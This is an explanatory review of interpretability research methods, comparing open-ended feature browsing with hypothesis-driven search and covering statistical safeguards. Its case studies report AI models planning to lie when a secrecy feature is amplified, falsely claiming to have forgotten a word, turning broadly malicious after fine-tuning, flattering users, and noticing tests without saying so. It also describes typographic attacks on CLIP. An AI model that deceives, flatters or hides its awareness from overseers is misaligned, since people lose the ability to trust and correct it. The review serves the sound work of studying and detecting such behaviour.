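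Reading what a model writes may soon work less well. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. For years the team mainly tried to break models down fully into interpretable parts. As of December 3, 2026, it gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models think at different levels of abstraction.

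Another reason is the growing need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI on real people and systems. An investigator knows what the model did but may have no idea why, so the work starts with a specific question but no fixed set of possible answers. This suits how Lindsey's group was already working a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues write that the group picks an interesting behaviour, tries whatever tools seem promising until it understands what is going on, and uses objective tasks mostly as a final check. They consider the group unusually successful but doubt that many of their readers could work with so few constraints.

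Neither team has run a controlled comparison of the two strategies, so both rest on the teams' experience. The DeepMind researchers disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. They accept that it may produce the most important discoveries but think too many people choose it because they enjoy it.

### When each starting point makes sense

A hypothesis is the better place to start if the behaviour already has a name and the researcher can write examples with and without it. To study awareness of being tested, the researcher might write 200 prompts that look like tests and 200 similar ones that don't, record the activation vector h for each, and subtract the averages:

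v = mean(h on test prompts) − mean(h on other prompts)

Contrasting the two sets of prompts takes minutes and gives a direction, v, to try on new prompts. Searching a feature browser for "evaluation" works only if the SAE has learned a suitable feature and someone has labelled it correctly. However, v will also pick up any other difference between the two sets, such as a more formal tone in the test prompts, so the researcher has to match the sets closely.

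Browsing makes more sense if nobody can list the plausible explanations, or if the obvious ones have already failed. It also suits a new kind of model that few people have examined, where striking patterns may still be easy to find. It helps a great deal if the tools already exist and leads take little effort to check, since most leads will be wrong. For less experienced researchers, Nanda and colleagues often recommend a compromise: pick a provisional task, explore it for a few days, and change it if it no longer seems worthwhile.

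Whether researchers start by browsing or with a hypothesis, they should divide the texts in half before looking at any of them. They can use one half for browsing and for making plots that the hypothesis doesn't call for, and should leave the other half unopened until they have written down a prediction to test on it.

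## Discoveries that began with browsing

Some findings that researchers show in a viewer began when someone browsing there noticed something nobody had been looking for. Others came from a calculation or a deliberate search, and the viewer only illustrated them afterwards. Only the first kind is evidence that browsing can lead to discoveries, and even then an easier method, such as rewording the prompt or reading what the model wrote, might have found the same thing.

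### Neurons that respond to written words

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a vision model trained on images and text together. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov looked through the pictures that most strongly activated its neurons and came across one neuron that responded to spiders, to the written word "spider", and to Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) credit the discovery to these example pictures. Nobody seems to have predicted it, and OpenAI reported surprise that many of CLIP's neurons resembled neurons that doctors had recorded in epilepsy patients, which respond to a particular person across photographs, sketches and the written name.

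If one neuron responds to both a thing and its name, adding the written name to an image might be enough to fool the model. CLIP had a finance neuron that responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When the researchers put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder reported that a handwritten note saying "iPod" likewise made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. Chelsea Voss tested these "typographic attacks" on two kinds of classifier built on CLIP and confirmed the effect.

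Browsing played a smaller part in the discovery of the attack than in the discovery of the neurons. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that the model was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team knew that it used text to classify images. Anyone who suspected this could have tested it by sticking a note on an apple, without looking at any neurons. The neurons help explain why the attack works, which the test alone would not.

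Browsing CLIP's neurons also turned up associations that nobody had been looking for. One neuron linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. A test of CLIP's outputs could have caught either association, but only if the tester had thought to check for it. A tester probably would have checked for the second, because photo-tagging software had already publicly confused dark-skinned people with gorillas.

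### Heads that copy what came next last time

The induction score on Neuronpedia is meant to find induction heads. If "Mrs Dursley" appears in a story and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it as the next word. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described these heads in 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of very small models with attention heads but no MLP neurons.

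Calculation and browsing both contributed to the discovery of induction heads. From the weights, the researchers worked out which heads in the second layer depended on heads in the first. They then looked at those heads' attention patterns on ordinary prose and could easily see them attending to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. But ordinary prose is full of names and stock phrases, so the heads might only have learned which words go together. To rule this out, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens, which have no associations to learn, and then repeated it. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy. The researchers also learned from the weights that a head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position, and the induction head attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one.

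In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are responsible for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in its context. They measured this ability by how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It improved abruptly during the short period of training when induction heads formed. Single-layer models, which can't form these heads in the usual way, showed no such jump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form the heads, the jump appeared there too. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the ability improved at the same time as the heads formed, so both could have a common cause.

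A script can now find induction heads in any open model in seconds by feeding the model repeated random tokens and scoring every head, but nobody could have written that script before knowing what to score. Anyone who logged predictions during training could have seen the abrupt jump, but they could not have traced it to a particular kind of head from the log alone.

### Why 9.11 looked bigger than 9.8

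Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released an interface called Monitor in October 2024. It shows which neurons are active while a user chats with Llama 3.1 8B and groups neurons whose machine-written labels are similar. In the lab's best-known example, a user asked the model whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, and it wrongly answered 9.11.

When the model said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, Monitor showed groups of neurons for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off neurons connected with dates and the Bible, the model answered correctly. Without Monitor, one might have guessed that the model had compared 8 with 11 and ignored place value.

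This discovery began in a viewer, and few people would have thought of the explanation. But a single corrected answer doesn't establish it. The model may have been close to a tie, so many disturbances could have produced the right answer, and a neuron labelled "Bible verses" may respond to any pair of numbers with a punctuation mark between them. A quick test is to ask the model about 200.8 and 200.11, which can't be dates and don't look like Bible verses. If it makes the error just as often with these numbers, the explanation is at best incomplete.

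Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a more general guess in the Latent Space podcast interview *The Utility of Interpretability*. Ameisen's team hadn't studied the question, but Ameisen suspected that one part of the model does the comparison correctly and is narrowly outweighed by another part that gets it wrong. Both guesses could be right, because the neurons for dates and verses could belong to the part that gets it wrong.

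### A deliberate search for deception

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues), produced the best-known features for deception, sycophancy and unsafe code, though critics have accused it of cherry-picking. Hardly any of these features came from open-ended browsing. The team trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, which was far too many to read through. They usually wrote a prompt about a concept that interested them and looked at the features it activated, often adding contrasting prompts to weed out features for things like punctuation. For unsafe code, they trained a linear classifier on feature activations from a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, then looked for features that separated the two.

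The researchers were therefore looking for these features by name, and the dashboards show what they found. They then tested the features by changing their activations. When they held a secrecy feature at five times its highest observed activation, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. A feature for sycophantic praise, at the same strength, made it lavish compliments on someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". The unsafe-code feature made it write a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. These effects are strong, but the activations were well above any the researchers had seen the model produce by itself. The tests show what each feature can make the model do, but leave open how much it contributes to the model's normal behavior.

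One result in the paper came closer to browsing. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, which it can't do while the word is still in the conversation, and it claimed to have complied. They started from this specific lie, with no theory about which feature mattered, and looked at the features active just before the reply. They noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not really forget.

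As a less demanding alternative, Templeton and colleagues tried subtracting the model's average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But they built each direction from only the handful of examples they had needed to find the SAE feature. Two hundred matched prompts might have worked better, and the team accepts that the SAE's advantage may not matter in practice.

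They also caution that the work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety. A model that has read many stories of betrayal will have some representation of betrayal, so finding one isn't alarming. Knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and both are different from lying. They write that the more interesting question is when such features activate.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

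In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nobody had trained the model to be malicious, and learning to write insecure code doesn't by itself explain why it became so.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect extends beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write wrong answers to them. Further training (fine-tuning) on any one of these small datasets produced broad misalignment. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

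The team expected that the model's activations would reveal which concepts had changed, but had no particular concept in mind. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated, for each feature i,

Δᵢ = (average activation after) − (average activation before)

They sorted the features by this difference, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one separately, adding the feature's vector at every token, and had another model grade the replies. For the strongest candidates, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent. This left ten features that could make a normal model misaligned when added and make a misaligned model behave better when subtracted.

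The researchers worked out what the ten features were about only at this point, by reading the texts that activated them and asking a model for labels. The feature with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as two Germans joking about their attacks in the Second World War. In chat data, it was active on prompts asking the assistant to play someone without scruples, such as a careers adviser who ignores law and ethics. They called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

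So the researchers used browsing to interpret the features here, not to find them. An advantage of this order is that they did not choose features that looked sinister and then search for an effect. But they already knew that the feature made models malicious when they labeled it, which may have influenced the label. The tokens it promoted most included "killing" and "assault", but the top two were "/car" and "allot".

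Their explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, and the rest of that character's behaviour follows. Some evidence besides the steering supports this. Among models fine-tuned on the team's synthetic data, the feature's increase separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, whereas the misalignment score stayed at zero until 25% of the health-advice data or 75% of the code data was bad.

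The toxic persona feature doesn't account for everything that looks like misalignment. Some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave slightly garbled and occasionally malicious answers, even though the feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon. If they are right, a monitor that tracked only this feature would have missed it.

Two methods that take less work than an SAE come close to the same result. The first is reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and after the team rewarded it for bad answers, that reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or AntiGPT. A person reading it could have come up with the persona hypothesis without an SAE. But GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning, and reading also misses whatever a model leaves unwritten, such as the unspoken awareness of being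 tested that researchers reported in Claude Opus 4.6. The second method, which Soligo and colleagues used and Wang and colleagues describe, takes the difference between a model's average activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models behave better. This gives much the same control over the behaviour, but the direction doesn't by itself suggest a character, as the SAE features did.

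Wang and colleagues say that SAEs got them to an answer faster than simpler methods, but they call their case relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could measure it automatically, and could compare the model with a version from just before the change. In a partial test of harder conditions, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, as if nobody had noticed the misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to pick them out from the other 96 by reading dashboards.

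### Large differences that cause nothing

The team ranked features by how much their activation had increased, but this ranking was a poor guide to which features mattered. The toxic persona feature ranked 10th, and none of the nine above it made the final list. The other features on that list ranked between 31st and 573rd.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, took up this problem. A feature can become much more active after fine-tuning without causing the behaviour in question, and one that does cause it may change too little to reach the shortlist. Steering with all 2 million features would settle the matter but costs too much. They therefore used attribution, which estimates a feature's effect on a particular reply from a single gradient calculation:

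δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's vector, a is the model's activation vector at one token of the prompt, and ā is its average over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the loss on the reply would change if the activations moved slightly, and a lower loss means a more probable reply. For δ to be large and positive, the feature must be unusually active and its activity must make the reply more likely. Suppose one feature is 3 units above its average but each unit lowers the loss by only 0.01, while another is 0.5 above and each unit lowers it by 0.4. Their δ values are 0.03 and 0.2. Ranking by activation would put the first feature above the second, although its effect is less than a sixth as large.

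The method needs only one model. For a model fine-tuned on bad health advice, the researchers collected 35 pairs of replies, each with one misaligned and one acceptable reply to the same prompt. They ranked features by the average difference in attribution between the two replies in a pair. The top 100 features in this ranking included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. Using 148 pairs, the researchers got the same result for a second problem, a model that was too ready to validate users' beliefs.

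The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient doesn't stay roughly constant between the feature's average and actual values, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing still checked the candidates by steering.

Their most surprising result was that the same feature ranked first for both problems. Its top-activating examples were long passages of political argument, so a language model labelled it as political. But it promoted tokens like "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it produced violent, inflammatory replies, so the researchers called it "provocative". A person browsing for the cause of misalignment would probably have skipped this feature because its dashboard was full of political commentary.

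Later work may be filtering out features of this sort. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) goes back to activation differences and takes the 200 features with the largest increases in each field. It then selects from these by hand, giving priority to features whose written explanations mention jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or a mocking tone. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the remaining features will look like misaligned personas whether or not personas fully explain the misalignment.

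### A rhyme that the model planned

Language models produce one token at a time, and many researchers doubted that they look further ahead. Anthropic's interpretability team studied the question in Claude 3.5 Haiku using rhyming verse. The team writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it set out to show the model did not plan. It expected the model to improvise until the end of the line, then pick a word that both rhymed and made sense. In that case, an attribution graph would show two parallel paths, one for sound and one for meaning, meeting at the last word.

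In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the attribution graph back from "rabbit", they found important features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for words rhyming with "it" led to features for "rabbit" and "habit", which led to the final word.

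This discovery came from a display, and it contradicted what the researchers expected. The graph describes a replacement model built from transcoders, so the team then intervened in the real model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit", the line ended in "crabbit", according to Ameisen's account in Latent Space. They also tried suppressing both words while adding a feature for "green" at each position in the poem, and this changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.

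That last result is the most persuasive, because if the features only made certain words more likely, adding the features just before the end of the line should work at least as well. The plan also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" feature promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the "like" in "like a starving rabbit", and suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the wording to suit "habit".

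To test whether this held beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One of the successes they show ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word. The 70% result shows only that the model will follow an injected plan. The evidence that it makes its own plans comes from the suppression experiments and from finding the features in the first place. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their transcoder lacked the right features for the rest, or the model doesn't always plan.

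Once researchers knew where to look, they could study rhyme planning with methods that required fewer resources. In *Where’s the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and patching to test three families of open models at more than ten sizes. The probes detected the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. Probes alone would have suggested that nearly all the models plan, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information to choose its words. *What’s the plan?* (2026), which compares models on several measures of implicit planning, reports circuits that parallel those in Haiku.

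In principle, a probe could have found the plan in 2025, but only if someone had suspected that a rhyme was stored at the line break, and the team that discovered it had expected otherwise. The graph covered every position at once, so the researchers could find the plan even if they were wrong about where to look.

### What the cases share, and the searches nobody reports

In each of these cases, the display helped the researchers decide what to change, such as the input, the activations or the architecture. The display was not conclusive by itself, but the researchers then made the change and tested their idea against a result that could have proved them wrong.

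Very little of the browsing was aimless. The Spider-Man neuron comes closest to a discovery made by scrolling. In the other cases, the researchers had already narrowed the search to one wrong answer, one rhyme, or the features that a script had ranked highest. They usually knew what the model did and wanted to know why. The methods that take less work mostly need someone to propose an explanation first, which they can then confirm quickly and on many models.

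These examples all come from searches that worked. A researcher who spends a week looking through features and finds nothing seldom writes a paper about it, so readers can't tell how often browsing leads to a discovery. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about this. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample. That estimate rests on the team's own judgement of when it had understood something, and the share of explanations that later proved correct could be lower.

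A few failed searches have been published. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise their own photographs of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron and concluded that the model stores the information in some other form. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. In both cases the model's behaviour showed that it had the knowledge, but someone who searches for a deception feature and doesn't find one has no such check.

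Scripted searches leave a better record than browsing does. Wang and colleagues can report starting with 2.1 million features, steering with 1,000 and keeping ten, because a program did the counting. Someone clicking through dashboards could also count the pages they opened and the ideas they dropped, and publish those counts with the finding.

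## Ruling out selection, chance and artefacts of the tool

If researchers report how many pages they opened and how many ideas they dropped, readers can judge how much selection went into a finding. A dashboard can look convincing because the model has learned something. It can also look convincing because the researcher chose what to show, because one page in a long search was bound to look good, or because the method produces such pages from any network. Showing more examples of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations. Depending on which error they want to rule out, researchers need a record of the search, a random sample, fresh data or an untrained network for comparison.

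### Four kinds of selection

Researchers cherry-pick when they show favourable examples without saying how they chose them or what else they saw. For example, a researcher might steer a model with an "honesty" feature on thirty prompts and publish only the three replies that improved. A reader who saw the other 27 would probably conclude that the feature does very little. The researcher can avoid this by publishing all thirty replies, or a random sample of them.

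The multiple comparisons problem can arise even if the researcher hides nothing about a feature. A feature's page can be accurate and still look convincing only because the researcher opened so many pages, as in the search for a deception feature in the Gemma Scope map. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) warns that interactive tools let people test many hypotheses in a few clicks without stating them.

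A researcher can also go wrong with a single test by deciding how to run it after seeing the data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this the garden of forking paths, and Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, applied the idea to visual browsing. Say a researcher plans to compare a deception feature's activation on lies and on honest answers. The plot shows no difference at the last token, so the researcher averages over the whole reply, leaves out two prompts that the model misread, and uses a later layer. Each choice is defensible, and the researcher calculates only one p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real difference). But different data would have led to different choices, and three two-way choices allow eight analyses. In interpretability, Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits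 researchers find, the sets of model parts they credit with a task, vary with minor decisions about the analysis.

The last error is to write up a hypothesis as if it came before the data that suggested it. For example, a researcher might notice while browsing that a feature for legal language is active when the model lies, then write "we hypothesised that deception draws on legal vocabulary" and report the same prompts as the test. Readers can't tell that the hypothesis came from those prompts. Pu and Kay recall that Tukey called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmatory ones. Registering the prediction publicly before the test makes this error harder to make.

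### How often a search finds only luck

It doesn't take many pages for luck to produce a convincing one. Suppose people see a pattern in 14% of meaningless sets of examples, which is roughly the rate in one experiment with human annotators. If the pages are independent, the chance of at least one such set in 20 pages is

1 − 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.95

The chance of finding at least one patterned set is 53% by the fifth page. A researcher who looks through 20 pages should expect about three, so finding one is no evidence that the feature means anything.

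Two common corrections for this need a p-value for each candidate. For example, a researcher might test five features that looked like deception features on new texts, half of them deceptive, and get a p-value for each feature. Bonferroni correction divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, here giving 0.01. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the k-th of m a limit of 0.05 × k/m. The researcher finds the last candidate within its limit, then accepts it and every candidate before it.

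| Feature | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Four features pass without correction for multiple tests. Only A passes with Bonferroni, while A, B and C pass with Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni is the better choice if even one false positive would be a serious problem, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a shortlist that someone will check further. If all 16,384 features in the Gemma Scope map were tested with Bonferroni, a feature would need a p-value below about three in a million to pass.

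Neither method helps if the researcher doesn't know how many comparisons to count. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people are wrong when they judge charts by eye. They gave 28 students up to 15 minutes to explore a dataset about either shoppers or sleepers with a charting tool. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which relationships were real. They asked the students to write down only reliable observations, but more than 60% of these were false. Zgraggen (2018), in the dissertation *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, reports that the students made 155 observations, and that when a student said there was an effect, it was false 74% of the time on average.

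The 60% figure depends on how many real correlations the data contained. The shopping data had 12 attributes, which make 66 possible pairs, and the researchers had built in correlations for only six of the pairs. A student who picked pairs at random would have been wrong about 90% of the time. Nobody knows the corresponding proportion for SAE features, so the figure doesn't carry over to feature browsers.

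The researchers compared remedies by turning each observation into a statistical test. When they ran the tests on the data that the students had already seen, 11% of the accepted findings were false, even with a correction for the number of observations reported. The figure fell to about 5 or 6% with a newly generated dataset, and about as far with the old data when the correction also counted comparisons that students had made but not reported. There were 620 of these, or four for every observation reported. To find them, the researchers replayed a recording of each session with the student, including eye movements, and asked what the student had been looking for at each step. Hardly anyone who browses features will do this, so fresh data is the easier remedy.

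Better displays of uncertainty may also reduce false discoveries. In *Odds and insights*, a crowd-sourced study, participants could not control false discoveries as well as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but with some displays of uncertainty they made fewer than they would have with no correction. Feature dashboards typically show no uncertainty.

### Controlling false discoveries in an automated search

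Language models can now do the browsing, and they make the same mistake faster. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studied systems in which one model questions another and reports patterns in its behaviour. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and finding prompts that make an image generator draw too many cats of one colour. These patterns are in outputs rather than activations, but an automated search through features would face the same problem.

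In existing methods, the model that searches for patterns also judges its own findings, and it readily reports a rule after seeing a few matching examples. The researchers tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated false discovery rates of at least 40% for these methods, and close to 100% in the worst cases.

Their basic remedy splits the budget of queries in half. The searching model uses one half to propose patterns, and a statistical test uses the other half to check them on new outputs. The test converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no real pattern. To accept k patterns out of at most K, at a target false discovery rate α, each of the k must have an e-value of at least

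K / (k × α)

With K = 20 and α = 0.1, a single pattern needs an e-value of at least 200 to pass, but ten patterns all pass if each has at least 20. The researchers used a refinement that lowers these thresholds somewhat. Unlike the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, this one holds regardless of how the tests depend on each other. That would matter for SAE features, since many respond to overlapping sets of texts.

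The correction brought false discoveries down to around the 10% target, but it also removed 36% of the true discoveries on average. The researchers recovered some of the loss with a method called DISCO, which bases the limit on the number of patterns tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance. In DISCO's standard form, the model that picks the next pattern to test receives only a coarse record of the evidence so far and none of the outputs. This stops it from adjusting its hypotheses to fit the data.

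Madras and colleagues counted a pattern as true if it recurred in prompts generated the same way, so a pattern that passes may fail with prompts that someone else writes. A few of their corrected searches also exceeded the target, possibly because some hypotheses were too loosely worded to test properly.

### Picked examples and random samples

The field's best-known accusation of cherry-picking came on the day Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Casper (2024) wrote in *EIS XIII* that the paper followed earlier high-profile work in presenting "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". (A streetlight demo uses a case chosen because it is easy to study.) About two weeks earlier, Casper had published predictions about ten things the paper might achieve, and he judged that it had achieved three. It had shown that SAEs could find features relevant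 to safety, but not that they were better than other methods at any practical task.

Some commenters defended the paper. One said it was important to know whether SAEs work on large models, and that independent researchers could not run that experiment. Another asked whether the steering results counted as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers should have fixed a list of changes in advance, tried to make them with SAEs, and compared the results with those of existing methods. Fixing the list in advance prevents cherry-picking because the changes that fail stay on the list.

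Whether the examples were a fair choice depends on the claim. Templeton and colleagues described how they searched for features by topic, and one good example found this way is enough to show that a model has a feature for secrecy. But the paper also claimed that "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". Casper singled out this sentence as overselling. The criticism is partly justified, because the sentence is about SAE features in general and hand-picked examples can't support it.

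Anthropic had already used a good remedy in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and took random samples of features and of neurons. A member of the team then rated them without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, so a unit could not score well on its top examples alone. The rubric gave points for four things:

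- how confident the rater was in an interpretation
- how well the activations fitted it
- how well the output tokens that the unit promoted fitted it
- how specific it was

The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above about 8 quite interpretable.

Random sampling ruled out cherry-picking, and blind rating stopped the rater from knowingly favouring features. A score of 12 would be hard to judge without the neurons for comparison. But the only rater was from the team that had built the SAEs, and may have guessed which units were features from how tidy they looked. The result also came from a tiny model.

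Other researchers can do this with little work. Someone with a new SAE could draw 50 features with a random number generator, mix them with 50 neurons, and ask a colleague to rate all of them. If the colleague finds 35 of the 50 features readable, the share of readable features in the whole dictionary is probably between 56% and 81%, which a page of striking examples could not show.

### Running the same method on a random network

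Even if a random sample shows that readable features are common, they may reflect patterns in the text alone rather than anything the model learned. Researchers can check this by running the method on a null network, a copy of the model with the same architecture but random weights.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made this check well known in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the saliency maps after each layer. The maps from some methods soon degraded, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation still outlined the object in the photograph after the network could no longer recognise it. The method was behaving much like an edge detector, so its maps could not explain the classifier's decisions.

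Méloux and colleagues set out the check as a formal test. The researcher first chooses a number T that measures how good an explanation is, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculates it for the trained network. The next step is to make B copies of the network with fresh random weights and run the entire method again on each one. It isn't enough to apply the old probe or SAE to the new activations, because the question is what the method would have found if it had started from a random network. The p-value is

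p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so 20 is about the smallest number worth using.

The test was tried on BERT, an early language model from Google, with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, which many researchers would take as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words in a review already reveal a lot about its sentiment, and enough of that information remains after passing through random layers for a probe to use. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on BERT than on the random copies only at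 the middle layers.

A third experiment gave a more positive result. Researchers had found that probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and had suggested that the model contains a map of the world. In Pythia-160m, the vectors for the tokens in a place name accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The probe did slightly better with trained layers than with random ones, and by the last few layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The trained layers do seem to add some information about location, but most of what the probe reads was already in the token vectors.

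### Labels for features of networks that never learned anything

SAE features do surprisingly badly on this check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each model. One version was the model before any training, and others had new random weights of the same average size as the trained ones. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so there was no consistent input to find patterns in.

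For each SAE, they picked 100 features at random and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them. The model then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, labels for features of random networks scored about as well as those for trained networks. Only the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that similar scores separated the two in one-layer models.

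The paper's sample pages suggest why the scores are so close. A feature from a network with entirely random weights activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another, from a network before training, activates on "trainers", whether the word means people, medical training devices or running shoes. A random network still turns the same token into roughly the same vector each time, so an SAE can easily learn a feature for that token. The feature is consistent and easy to label even though the network has learned nothing.

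Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some features were active on many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. Features of random networks mostly remained active on only one or a few tokens. The two kinds of network therefore differ in a way that the average label score doesn't show, and Heap and colleagues don't conclude that features from trained models are meaningless. A feature that responds to deceit expressed in many different words would be much better evidence of learning than one that responds to the word "lie", although both could get the same score.

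The experiment covered one family of models and 100 features per SAE. It did not use the full test that Méloux and colleagues describe, which would have required training at least 20 random SAEs for each comparison. For methods that don't require a new SAE, random comparisons can take very little extra compute. Shuffling the labels of a probe's training examples, for instance, reuses activations the researcher has already stored.

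### What a random network cannot settle

The researcher has to choose what to randomise, and that choice determines what the comparison tests. A copy with entirely random weights shows whether training matters at all. A copy that keeps the trained token vectors and randomises only the layers shows whether the layers add anything to those vectors. A half-trained copy can show whether a pattern appeared late in training. A feature might outperform the first baseline but not the second, so a paper that reports "better than random" without saying what was randomised leaves out something important.

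Failing the test doesn't prove that the information is absent either. BERT's early layers contain information about parts of speech, since a probe can read it. The test shows only that the probe's success isn't evidence that those layers computed it.

Méloux and colleagues call passing this test a low bar, because it rules out explanations that would fit any network but can't distinguish between two that both fit the trained one. In a large network, several routes can each be enough to produce the same answer. One team might find a circuit that uses some heads, another team might find one that uses different heads, and both circuits could easily beat every random copy. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many incompatible explanations that fitted equally well. Testing against more random copies doesn't help choose between two such explanations. The researcher has to find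 an intervention for which they predict different results, or report both.

A feature with the wrong label can also pass. A feature that responds to contract disputes but is labelled "deception" may well be something that only a trained network would have.

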